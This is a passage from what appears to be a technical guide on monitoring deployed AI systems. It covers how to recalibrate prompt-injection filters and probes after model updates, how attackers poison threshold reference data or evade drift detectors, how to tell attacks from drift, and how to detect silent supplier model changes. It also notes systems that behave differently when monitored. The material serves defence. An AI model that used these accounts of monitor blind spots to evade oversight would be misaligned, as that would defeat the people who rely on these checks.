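A separate input filter gives the same text the same score before and after the assistant is fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone does not require recalibrating the filter. But the attacks it misses may matter more afterward. If the old assistant ignored a hidden instruction that the filter let through, and the new one follows it, the combined system is less secure even though the filter's statistics have not changed. The provider should test the filter and assistant together.

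Filters can also fail when the attacks change. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three public prompt-injection filters, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Each filter had a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in an ordinary collection, and Biswas kept it fixed while changing the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

All three filters did badly on instructions to translate or encode the assistant's answer when these were hidden in emails and tables. Such instructions contain no harmful words, and further tests indicated that the filters reacted mainly to harmful content rather than to out-of-place instructions. The filters let through most of the injections that worked on two live language models.

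The filters gave the missed attacks scores very close to zero, so lowering the threshold a little would not catch them. Sending uncertain cases to a person or a larger model would not help either, because these attacks did not score as uncertain. Kramár and colleagues describe a system of this kind, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes those that score between two thresholds to a language model. This works only if the cases the probe would get wrong fall between the thresholds. A shift in the scores after retraining would also change how many requests reach the more expensive language model.

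Two studies found that filters for harmful requests did worse on disguised or new prompts. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised in three different ways. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one filter's accuracy was 6.5 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public tests, and another's was 40.6 points lower, falling from 64.8% to 24.1%. A fall like that calls for retraining or replacing the filter, because no threshold can separate attacks from normal requests if both receive the same scores.

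### How to recalibrate a monitor

Rao and colleagues found in March 2026 that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI were still at an early stage, so a provider has to assemble its own procedure. A reasonable one has five steps:

1. Replay stored traffic through the old and new models.
2. Compare the two sets of scores.
3. Refit the monitor if necessary, then reset its threshold on trusted data.
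4. Run the old and new monitors together for a while.
5. Tag every log entry with the model and monitor versions.

The replay needs the original messages, because old scores alone can't show how the new model would respond. Staff must first disconnect the assistant from real tools, or it could issue old refunds a second time. Replaying also gives the new spam filter a baseline for its first day, since it can score last month's messages before it goes live. Replaying works less well for long support conversations, because the customers were replying to the old assistant's answers.

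To compare the models, staff should count how many harmless messages reach the existing threshold under each one. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of updates and model layers. Counting identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly ruled out 88.6% of the others. An estimate from only the average and spread of the scores did about as well. A rule based on the AUROC identified 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved.

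The number of harmless examples needed to reset a threshold depends on how rare false alarms should be. Berlin gives this approximation:

*n* = 4 / (*r*² × *p*)

Here *p* is the target false-alarm rate and *r* is the acceptable relative error at about 95% confidence. For a target of 0.1% with a relative error of 25%, the provider needs 4 / (0.25² × 0.001) = 64,000 examples. At a million requests a day, that would mean between about 750 and 1,250 false alarms daily. A target of 1% with the same relative error needs only 6,400 examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had 23 independent harmless examples for one of its tests and concluded that these could not support even a 10% target.

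Staff also need to decide whether to measure false alarms per message or per conversation. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has about an 18% chance of triggering an alarm, assuming the errors are independent. To limit false alarms per conversation, the provider should set the threshold using each conversation's highest message score.

After resetting the threshold, staff should run known attacks through the monitor, because a new threshold can't help if the new scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly. In nine of Shire and Kim's tests, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 98% and 102% of its target. But in the test with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before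 the update.

Testing a detector on known attacks can also reveal deliberate tampering. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and lowered the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt. In one of the three categories they tested, detection fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five attempts, without a warning from either the AUROC rule or the false-alarm estimate. A check on 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category caught all three of those attempts. But they designed the check after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

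Running the old and new monitors together shows which requests only one of them flags. This takes little extra compute for a text filter, but an old probe needs activations from the old model, so the provider has to send copies of some requests to that model as well. Staff can then read a sample of the requests on which the monitors disagree before switching the old monitor off.

During a staged release, two model versions serve customers at once, so an analyst can't tell from an alarm's date which version it came from. Each log entry therefore needs the model version, the monitor version, the threshold and the raw score. The analyst can then see whether alarms have jumped for both versions or only for the new one.

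### Which traffic should define normal?

A threshold can be reset using recent traffic, which is representative but may contain the attack, or an old trusted set, which is clean but may be outdated. Keeping a trusted set for checking new models involves the same trade-off.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) measured how setting thresholds on unrepresentative data affects false alarms. It set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. On messages from real users, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. With only 200 examples, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked better on another, though not perfectly.

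Recalibrating on recent traffic can fail even when no one has tampered with the reference data. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the same share of live traffic above the threshold before and after an update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic in between, the method raised the threshold to hold that share steady. On seven of the nine tests, the probe then caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 37% to 42% before the update. Recalibrating this way during a wave of attacks would therefore make a monitor less sensitive.

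An attacker who can add to the reference set needs very few examples to raise the threshold. With 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts and a 1% target, ten prompts can score at or above the threshold. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with the harmful prompts that scored highest. These accounted for all ten prompts allowed at or above the threshold, so it rose above the scores of every harmless prompt and almost every harmful one. The probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

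Staff can defend against attacks hidden in this data by reviewing only the highest-scoring requests. In a set of 64,000 requests with a 0.1% false-alarm target, the threshold depends on roughly the 64 highest scores, so staff can read the top few hundred, remove any attacks and recalculate the threshold. An attacker trying to double the false alarms by lowering the threshold would have to add about 64,000 low-scoring requests, which would be much easier to notice.

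The provider can also calculate one threshold from recent traffic and another from the old trusted set. If the recent one is much higher, staff should read the requests that score between the two, because adopting the higher threshold would stop those requests from triggering alarms. The requests may come from customers asking about a new product, or from an attacker. Until staff know which, the provider can keep the lower threshold and accept the extra false alarms.

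This check would miss attacks that score like ordinary requests, but those attacks hardly affect the threshold, and the monitor was already missing them. The provider should also compare each refitted outlier detector with the original, as it does with retrained models, because reading only the highest-scoring requests would not protect the detector from gradual poisoning.

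## What should be watched after redeployment, and how can an attack be told from drift?

A recalibrated monitor gives the mail provider alarms at a known rate, but an alarm only shows that something is unusual. To find the cause, staff need records from before the alarm, such as logs of which help pages the support assistant read.

### What to record

Zhang and colleagues list fourteen threats to applications built on language models and match each one to evidence worth logging. They follow a request through eight stages. For the support assistant, these run from the customer's message, through the choice and use of tools, to the reply. Each stage produces its own logs, so the provider should label all the logs for a request with the same unique identifier. Without it, an analyst who finds an improper refund may not be able to trace the refund to the email that prompted it.

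The scheme comes from a February 2026 position paper that argues for monitoring the whole application. The paper does not measure detection rates, so its signals are suggestions about where to look.

For prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues suggest searching customers' messages for phrases that try to cancel earlier instructions, and for symbols that imitate the boundary between instructions and data. They also suggest logging the identifier, source, age and search rank of each document the assistant retrieves, along with a digest of the passage. Staff could then spot a help page that keeps turning up just before the assistant breaks a rule. Tool results with a known format allow a stricter check. If a refund tool that should return "yes" or "no" returns a sentence instead, something is wrong, whatever the sentence contains. This check could catch some of the harmless-sounding instructions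 that got past the filters Biswas tested, but it won't work for an email search, which normally returns free text.

Live data poisoning corrupts the data that a running system learns from or looks up. Signs include a jump in ratings from one region, such as a 400% rise in five-star scores, and feedback that arrives at fixed intervals, which suggests that a script is sending it. For help pages, the provider can compare the index before and after each update and look for bursts of near-identical documents. It can also compare the usage events that customers' apps sent with those that its analytics system received, since a mismatch may mean that someone has tampered with the data. The feedback checks would also work for the spam filter.

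Live model poisoning changes the deployed model or its settings. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording who submitted each update and raising an alarm if any account except the automated release system changes the model registry. They would also watch for programs that attach to the model's memory and for settings that point a server to a different file. These events have few harmless causes, so alarms on them should be more reliable than alarms on suspicious wording. Another suggestion, measuring how far an update moves the model's parameters, is less useful for a neural network trained from scratch, because two legitimate training runs can produce very different parameters.

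Signs of model theft include bursts of queries, successive queries that differ by only a word or two, and large downloads from the registry followed by large transfers out of the network. In the paper's example, a thief copies a legal-advice model by submitting about 50,000 carefully written scenarios. These would probably differ by much more than a word or two, so the provider would have to notice the volume of queries, which is harder if the thief spreads them over many accounts.

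The scheme covers ten other threats:

| Threat | Examples of evidence to log |
|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Invisible characters; text that splits into unusually many tokens |
| Response manipulation | Safety scores that fall during a conversation; unexpected changes to the assistant's memory |
| Overload and endless loops | Tool calls and tokens per request; a sudden drop in the use of cached answers |
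| Sensitive data leakage | Personal data that a scanner found in a reply but nobody removed |
| Disclosure between customers | Cached answers that belong to another account |
| Leakage of memorised data | Many near-identical queries; requests for the model's word probabilities |
| Watermark removal | A watermark that is strong in the raw output but weak in the delivered text |
| Model drift | Distance from a trusted baseline; an unexplained rise in one kind of request |
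| Misinformation | Confident answers with weak supporting documents |
| Misuse | Reworded versions of refused requests; unusually large payments |

### How to measure drift

Correct labels often aren't available while a model is running, so organisations use changes in its inputs and predictions as substitutes for measuring accuracy directly (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, 2025).

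One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. The provider divides the data into bins, such as ranges of message length, and compares the share in each bin now with the share in the baseline:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Here *a* is the current share, *e* is the baseline share, and the sum runs over all bins. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary interpretation: a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

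Suppose the share of messages that the spam filter flags rises from 10% to 20%. There are two bins, flagged and not flagged:

PSI = (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 / 0.90) ≈ 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

The flagged share has doubled, yet the usual rule does not count this as a substantial change. The share would have to reach about 21% for the PSI to be 0.1. The PSI is even less sensitive to rare events. If the share of requests a monitor flags rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the PSI is only about 0.02.

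The fixed levels also don't adjust for sample size. The same review cites a proof that the index, suitably rescaled, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples when nothing has changed. With ten bins and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n* for *n* new observations. That is 0.18 for 50 observations, which looks like drift, but only 0.000009 for a million. For a provider with a million requests a day, a change could therefore be far too large to be due to chance and still produce a PSI below 0.1.

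In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured the small-sample problem on census data with 14 features. Singh simulated 30 days without drift and set the PSI alarm at 0.2. With 50 records a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 150 records it went off on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. It detected up to 90% of the days on which Singh had shifted people's ages. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, raised few false alarms but missed almost all of the drift. Singh concludes that correcting for the number of tests greatly reduces false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without the correction. Singh used only one dataset and changed only one feature, so the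 ranking of the methods might not hold for email.

For rare events, a count is often more useful than PSI. If the assistant's monitor has flagged between 900 and 1,100 requests on each recent Monday, a Monday with 1,500 needs an explanation, even though its PSI would be only about 0.0002.

None of these measures can find a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested label-free monitors on cases where the correct answers changed but the inputs did not. The monitors detected none of these cases in any of the five periods tested. Fraudsters who copy genuine delivery notices closely enough would create this kind of drift, and a better statistic for comparing messages would not reveal it. The provider needs some correct labels, which it can get by having staff check a sample of messages every day.

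### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

Suppose the assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. Spending three minutes on every alarm would take about 505 hours a day.

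Catching the last undetected attack would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the enormous number of harmless requests. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A second check that keeps 90% of the real alarms but only 1% of the false ones would leave about 89 real and 100 false alarms. It has to use different evidence, because two filters that react to the same words will make many of the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with fixed rules that need little computing for all requests and a language model for the risky or ambiguous ones.

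Grouping alarms by account can work even better. Suppose each honest customer sends five requests a day and each of five attackers sends 20. If false alarms are independent, only about two of the roughly 200,000 honest customers will trigger three or more alarms, while all five attackers almost certainly will. Staff would have about seven accounts to investigate. In practice, false alarms are less independent, since a customer who keeps asking about stolen passwords may trigger one every time. An attacker could also evade this check by sending one request from each of 100 accounts.

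### Signs that separate an attack from drift

Some changes are both drift and attack. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, affecting both the attacks and the normal activity around them. A new scam campaign, for example, is drift because it changes the spam filter's inputs, and an attack because criminals cause it deliberately. The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. The provider should train on the new messages if honest customers' mail has changed, but should keep false reports out of the training data if someone is feeding them to it.

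A sensible place to start is the latest release. Staff can take spam from last week and this week, check the labels, and run both the old and new filters on it. The results might look like one of these rows, which give the share of spam missed:

| Old filter, last week's spam | New filter, last week's spam | Old filter, this week's spam | New filter, this week's spam | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
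| 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% | The new filter is worse in general |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | The spam has changed |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% | This week's spam exploits a weakness in the new filter |

The last pattern is the most suspicious. A spammer may have found the weakness by trial and error or planted it through false feedback, so staff should look for reports about similar messages in the new filter's training data. A new kind of spam could also match the weakness by chance. The comparison requires messages that neither filter saw in training, and about 600 from each week to distinguish 2% from 5% reliably.

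A rise in reports that comes mostly from a few accounts is another sign of an attack. If "not spam" reports rise by 3,000 in a week and 300 accounts sent 2,700 of them, someone is probably coordinating those accounts. If the reports rise because the filter now blocks a bank's redesigned newsletter, they should come from thousands of unconnected customers. Staff should compare the figures with an ordinary week, because a small group of keen users may always send most of the reports.

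Timing only partly distinguishes attacks from drift. Scripts can send requests at regular intervals, and an attack may start within minutes, whereas customers' habits usually change over days. But a product launch can change legitimate traffic overnight, and Bursztein found that attacks on Google also tended to follow launches. A patient attacker can also imitate slow drift, as in Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment.

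The direction of the errors is harder for an attacker to disguise, because the errors have to serve the attacker's purpose. Ordinary drift often makes a filter both miss more spam and block more wanted mail. An attack is more likely if only one of these errors increases and the additional errors all help the same advertiser. For the support assistant, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing customer satisfaction ratings with how well the assistant follows the rules. If ratings improve while violations increase, customers may be rewarding the assistant for breaking the rules.

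Results on trusted data show whether the model itself has changed. If a filter scored 98% on the provider's checked messages last month and still does today, new mail is a more likely cause of the trouble than a damaged model, although a steady score does not rule out a backdoor. If the score has fallen, staff should suspect poisoning, a faulty training run or a replaced file.

These signs can disagree, and staff may need days to decide whether they are seeing an attack or drift. In the meantime, the provider can leave the suspicious data out of the next training set. If the data turns out to be legitimate, the filter will have adapted a week late, which usually does less harm than training it on an attacker's messages.

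### Attacks on the drift detector

Yang and colleagues tested attacks that had to deceive both a malware classifier and a drift detector. In their experiments, an organisation scans new software for malware, and staff inspect the files that look least like the training data, usually the top 500. Staff would therefore see about 8% of one collection of 6,212 new files and about 12% of another of 4,103. An attack succeeded only if the classifier judged the malware harmless and the file was not selected for inspection.

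One study tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each class in the training data. Transcendent calculates what share of a class's training examples are at least as unusual as the new file. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, used it to build imitation models, and searched for one set of changes that would disguise any malware. In one of the datasets, the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the files.

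Changes that fooled the classifier did not always fool the drift detector, possibly because an altered file can fall just across the classifier's boundary without resembling ordinary harmless software. Running both tools can therefore make evasion harder.

The same arrangement lets an attacker poison the training data, because the organisation adds the most unusual files to its next training set. The attacker can plant a backdoor for malware by submitting harmless programs that contain the trigger and look unusual enough to be selected. Checking the labels doesn't help, because staff correctly label these programs harmless. Yang and colleagues assumed that every added file came from the attacker, so their poisoning tests represent a worst case.

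*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes other ways to exploit a system that adapts to drift. An attacker can inject unusual data during a stable period to set off a false alarm, so that the system changes a model that was working well. During a genuine change, hostile data can slow, exaggerate or misdirect the adaptation. The paper argues that even an amount of hostile data that is small compared with the real change can slow the adaptation significantly.

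### Choosing a response

Before changing anything, staff should save the logs, the model files and the contents of the servers' memory, because a restart could erase evidence such as a temporary adapter. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by severity and reconstructing the sequence of events before choosing a remedy. But if the assistant is sending improper refunds, the provider should disconnect the refund tool at once and investigate afterwards. Customers would then have to wait for staff to handle their refunds, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service would have succeeded.

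Blocking accounts works quickly when a few of them cause most of the trouble. It can harm innocent people if the attacker has hijacked customers' accounts or shares a network address with them. It also alerts the attacker, who may return with new accounts and better disguises. If the provider blocks messages instead, customers can't report on them, so the provider loses the labels it needs to judge its own decision. Quarantining the messages and checking a sample would preserve that evidence.

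A new filter rule can stop a particular disguise within minutes, without changing the model. Staff should first test the rule on past legitimate mail. If the provider delivers eight million legitimate messages a day, a rule that wrongly blocks 0.01% of them will stop 800 a day. A broader rule is harder for spammers to evade by changing their wording, but it blocks more legitimate mail. Each emergency rule should have an expiry date so that the provider doesn't accumulate rules whose purpose nobody remembers.

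Rollback is the best choice when comparing the filters suggests that the release caused the problem. It does little if the spam has changed, because the old filter misses the new spam too. It can make matters worse by reopening old weaknesses or, after gradual poisoning, by restoring a version that is also poisoned.

Emergency retraining suits a real change that existing models can't handle, such as a wave of scams that both filters miss, if the provider has trustworthy labels. It is the most dangerous response to poisoning because the newest data may contain the most false reports. It also takes longer than a rule or a rollback, and a team in a hurry may skip the release tests. The provider can automate the training but should require a person to examine the recent data and approve the release, in case an attacker set off the drift alarm.

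Naveed and colleagues found mainly two responses in their sources, automatic blocking of unacceptable content and automated retraining. They recommend a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause to a remedy. Software would at first only suggest actions, then carry them out with a person's approval, and act alone only after it has proved reliable. They also recommend measuring how long recovery takes, whether the problem returns and whether the remedy causes trouble elsewhere.

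### What organisations report about monitoring

NIST report AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report collects their concerns but does not measure how many organisations have each problem.

Several participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, especially when people have to review cases or the monitoring has to follow an AI agent through a long task. Others had trouble hiring qualified staff or combining logs from systems spread over many machines. Some asked whether their organisations had ever established a baseline of normal performance. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

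Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specifically under security, which is deceptive behaviour, where a system acts differently because it detects monitoring. They treat many other security problems, such as unclear rules for reporting incidents, as common to all monitoring. One participant did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a conventional software flaw.

Naveed and colleagues counted how many of their 94 sources reported each problem and how many offered something that addressed at least part of it:

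| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Late or missing labels | 15 | 8 |
| Poorly chosen alarm thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and control of data | 10 | 6 |
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Cost | 8 | 14 |

Many tools measure drift, but less help is available with labels, privacy or deciding who should act. Finding the root cause of a fault was the most commonly reported problem. It appeared in 31 sources, but only a few offered direct support. Only two sources monitored changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers, the kind of drift that label-free monitors missed. These counts don't measure how serious each problem is, and they may make the available help look better than it is because 39 of the sources are websites for monitoring tools.

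The mail provider needs the text of customers' messages to search for prompt injection, but Zhang and colleagues list logs among the places where private data can leak. In one of their examples, a travel assistant books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's full card number. The provider can remove card numbers and passwords before storage, limit who can read the logs, and delete most message text after a few weeks while keeping digests and counts for longer. Deleting text too soon could make a slow attack impossible to reconstruct, so the provider has to keep the text for several retraining cycles.

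Late labels are a particular problem with weekly retraining. If customers take ten days on average to discover and report a phishing message, many reports of messages that one version of the filter missed will arrive after the provider has replaced it. The newest version will also look safer than it is, because most of its victims haven't reported anything yet. To compare versions fairly, the provider should assign each report to the version that handled the message and count only reports that arrive within a fixed number of days after delivery, the same for every version.

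## What can an organisation do when a supplier changes the model?

To match a phishing report to the model version that handled the message, the mail provider has to know which version was running. This is easy for the spam filter, because the provider trains it, but can be much harder for the support assistant if its model runs on a supplier's servers.

In that arrangement, the provider sends text to the supplier's application programming interface (API) and gets text back. The provider can't see the parameters, the data the supplier trained them on or the software that handles its requests. It therefore can't check the model file's digest, attach a probe or store the old version for a rollback. Even if it fine-tunes the model through the supplier's service, the fine-tuned model usually stays on the supplier's machines.

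### Fixed names, moving names and retirement dates

Each request names the model that should answer it. What that name guarantees depends on the supplier's terms:

- An announced version is a new model with a new name. The customer moves to it by changing the name in its own code.
- A pinned version is a name that the supplier promises to keep attached to one model.
- A moving alias is a name that the supplier points at newer models over time. The customer's code stays the same while the model behind it changes.
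- Forced retirement ends a version on a set date. After that, requests either fail or go to a replacement.

Similar model names can differ in whether they refer to a fixed model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-opus-4-6" and later names each refer to one fixed model. Older short names such as "claude-opus-4-5" are aliases for the latest dated release of that version. OpenAI also offers fixed "snapshots", but its *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one, undated name for that model. GPT-4.1 also had a dated name, so customers could see which release they had pinned.

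The model behind a moving alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four such changes for "chat-latest" between late June and late November 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google emails two weeks' notice before it changes a "latest" alias, which may point to a preview or experimental model.

Retirement terms vary more. The table compares those of OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Microsoft and Amazon (AWS's *Model lifecycle*). Microsoft sells access to many companies' models through its Azure cloud, and Amazon's Bedrock service is similar.

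| Supplier | Usual notice | Exceptions | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; less for safety or compliance | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Amazon and Google set their own dates on platforms they operate | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days; the date is normally 18 months after launch | 30 days for previews; less for security problems | Standard deployments move to a replacement unless the customer has opted out |
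| AWS, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models | 45 days for others | Requests fail |

Suppliers may not keep to these notice periods. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but it announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Retirement dates can also differ between platforms. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, while OpenAI planned to keep the same version running until January 2027.

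Microsoft moved standard deployments of that version to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered as a standard deployment. To test GPT-5.1 before the move, a customer would have needed to deploy it under another type. For the mail provider, such a move would change the base model, which calls for more testing than any other change, and it could happen without any action by the provider.

Retirement also affects fine-tuning. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models, and from 6 January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform. AWS blocks new fine-tuning jobs on a model once its notice period begins. If the mail provider then discovered poisoned examples in last quarter's data, it could no longer retrain the same base model without them. It would have to choose between continuing to use the poisoned version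 and moving to another model early.

### What can change behind a fixed name

Pinning fixes the model's parameters but not the software around the model. Anthropic warns that it can change its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic without changing the model name, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The safety classifiers matter most for security, because if the supplier loosens one, an attack that it used to block could reach the provider's assistant.

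Faults can also appear and disappear without a change to the model's name. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept the same names for the models and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case from 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Three times that same year, rogue employees or a faulty update changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot, and users of the social network X received the altered versions.

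### Detecting a change from outside

The simplest check is to send fixed test prompts on a schedule and score the answers. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou used benchmarks to compare versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Their comparison took thousands of queries, which would be expensive to repeat every day. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

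Another approach compares the text of responses without judging whether the answers are right. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, collects responses to the same prompts at two times and measures how much they differ, position by position. If responses from different times differ more than responses from the same time, the model has probably changed. If the model's parameters are public, the customer can also run its own copy for comparison. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that typically generates 100 local responses for each API response, then checks how the API's choice of words ranks under the local model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

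Some APIs return probabilities as well as words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. The API returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages ten responses from each period and calculates:

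difference = (1/*n*) × Σ |old average − new average|

The sum covers all *n* tokens that appeared. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the method shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups many times and counts how often these groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the change is significant at the 5% level.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed B3IT, a method for detecting model changes through APIs that return only text. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, and at zero the model should always choose the likeliest one. When two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the computation decide between them, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the model's parameters can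 break the tie, and then only one appears.

B3IT finds such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It samples five of these 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to choose either of two tokens will give three matching responses 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). If the responses are independent, all five prompts would give matching responses only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

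Both studies made small changes to open models with at most nine billion parameters and measured how well each method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones. The first three rows below come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 study. The 2026 study used more models, so small differences between the two studies' results mean little.

| Method | Requests | Yearly cost of hourly sampling | AUROC |
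|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 2,000 per comparison | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model Equality Testing | 500 per comparison | $146 | 0.670 |
| Log probability tracking | 20 per comparison | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| B3IT | 15 per check, after 250 reference samples | $2.20 | 0.90 |

In the 2026 study, Model Equality Testing did better at a temperature of zero, with an AUROC of 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. The experiments used deliberately subtle changes, some as small as a single step of fine-tuning, so a complete change of model should be easier to detect.

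An AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to monitor 189 real endpoints (models as offered by particular companies) for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted only differences at least 12 standard deviations above each endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved models with public parameters, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

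B3IT detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That sample favoured cheap endpoints, so the higher rate may not apply to the main suppliers. One change matched a public announcement by the hosting company Together AI that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the others have no such confirmation. In the earlier study, two hosting companies declined to give details of suspected changes and two didn't reply, so nobody can calculate how many of the detections were real.

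### Blind spots in outside detection

The cheapest methods don't work on some of the newest models. OpenAI doesn't let customers set a temperature for GPT-6 Astra or see its token probabilities. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and earlier API versions reject unusual values for Claude 4.7 and later models. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the model's first token was not visible. Even in 2025, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned probabilities. A mail provider that uses one of the restricted models has to rely on comparing text and running fixed tests.

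Small or partial changes are hard to detect with any method. The 2025 study found that fine-tuning with an adapter was difficult to detect because it alters the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. A malicious adapter like the one Red Hat built might therefore go unnoticed. A fault that affects 16% of requests would affect only two or three of B3IT's 15 test requests, which is probably too few to notice. A supplier could also recognise the test prompts and keep answering them with the old model, though it would risk its reputation if customers found out.

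None of these tests can show whether a change affects security. According to *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes from generated text, the approach can't establish why an application has started to behave differently, but developers can use it to decide whether to look at the model first. The mail provider should add its own security tests, such as 40 prompt injections a day against a copy of the assistant with simulated tools. After a week it would have 280 results, enough to reliably detect a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 5%. These tests should use the same model name, region and settings as the live assistant. A clear change in the results of either kind of test would be a reason to run the full release gate.

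### Dividing the work with the supplier

The supplier can see things that its customers can't. It knows when it has changed the parameters, router or classifiers, and it can read the model's internal activations and see traffic from many customers. If an attacker sent three probing requests to each of 500 companies, the attack would be very hard for any one company to notice, but the supplier might notice 1,500 similar requests.

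The organisation knows what the model is supposed to do. If a mail provider's assistant requests a refund of £80, the supplier sees a correctly formatted instruction to a tool. Only the mail provider can check whether the customer bought anything, whether the refund went to the right account and whether an instruction hidden in an email caused it. The provider also receives the complaints, so it should find out how to report bad model behaviour to the supplier before it needs to.

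A supplier's monitoring can interrupt the customer's service. OpenAI checks agents' work for signs of misalignment in supported requests to GPT-6 Astra, and these checks can trigger a safety alert or stop a conversation for review. The mail provider should log these stops separately from ordinary outages, because a sudden increase might be the first evidence of an attack or might mean that the supplier has changed its monitor.

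A contract can fill some of the gaps. The published terms mostly cover retirement, so a customer with enough bargaining power could also ask for:

- notice of changes to routing, safety classifiers or sampling that could affect the model's answers
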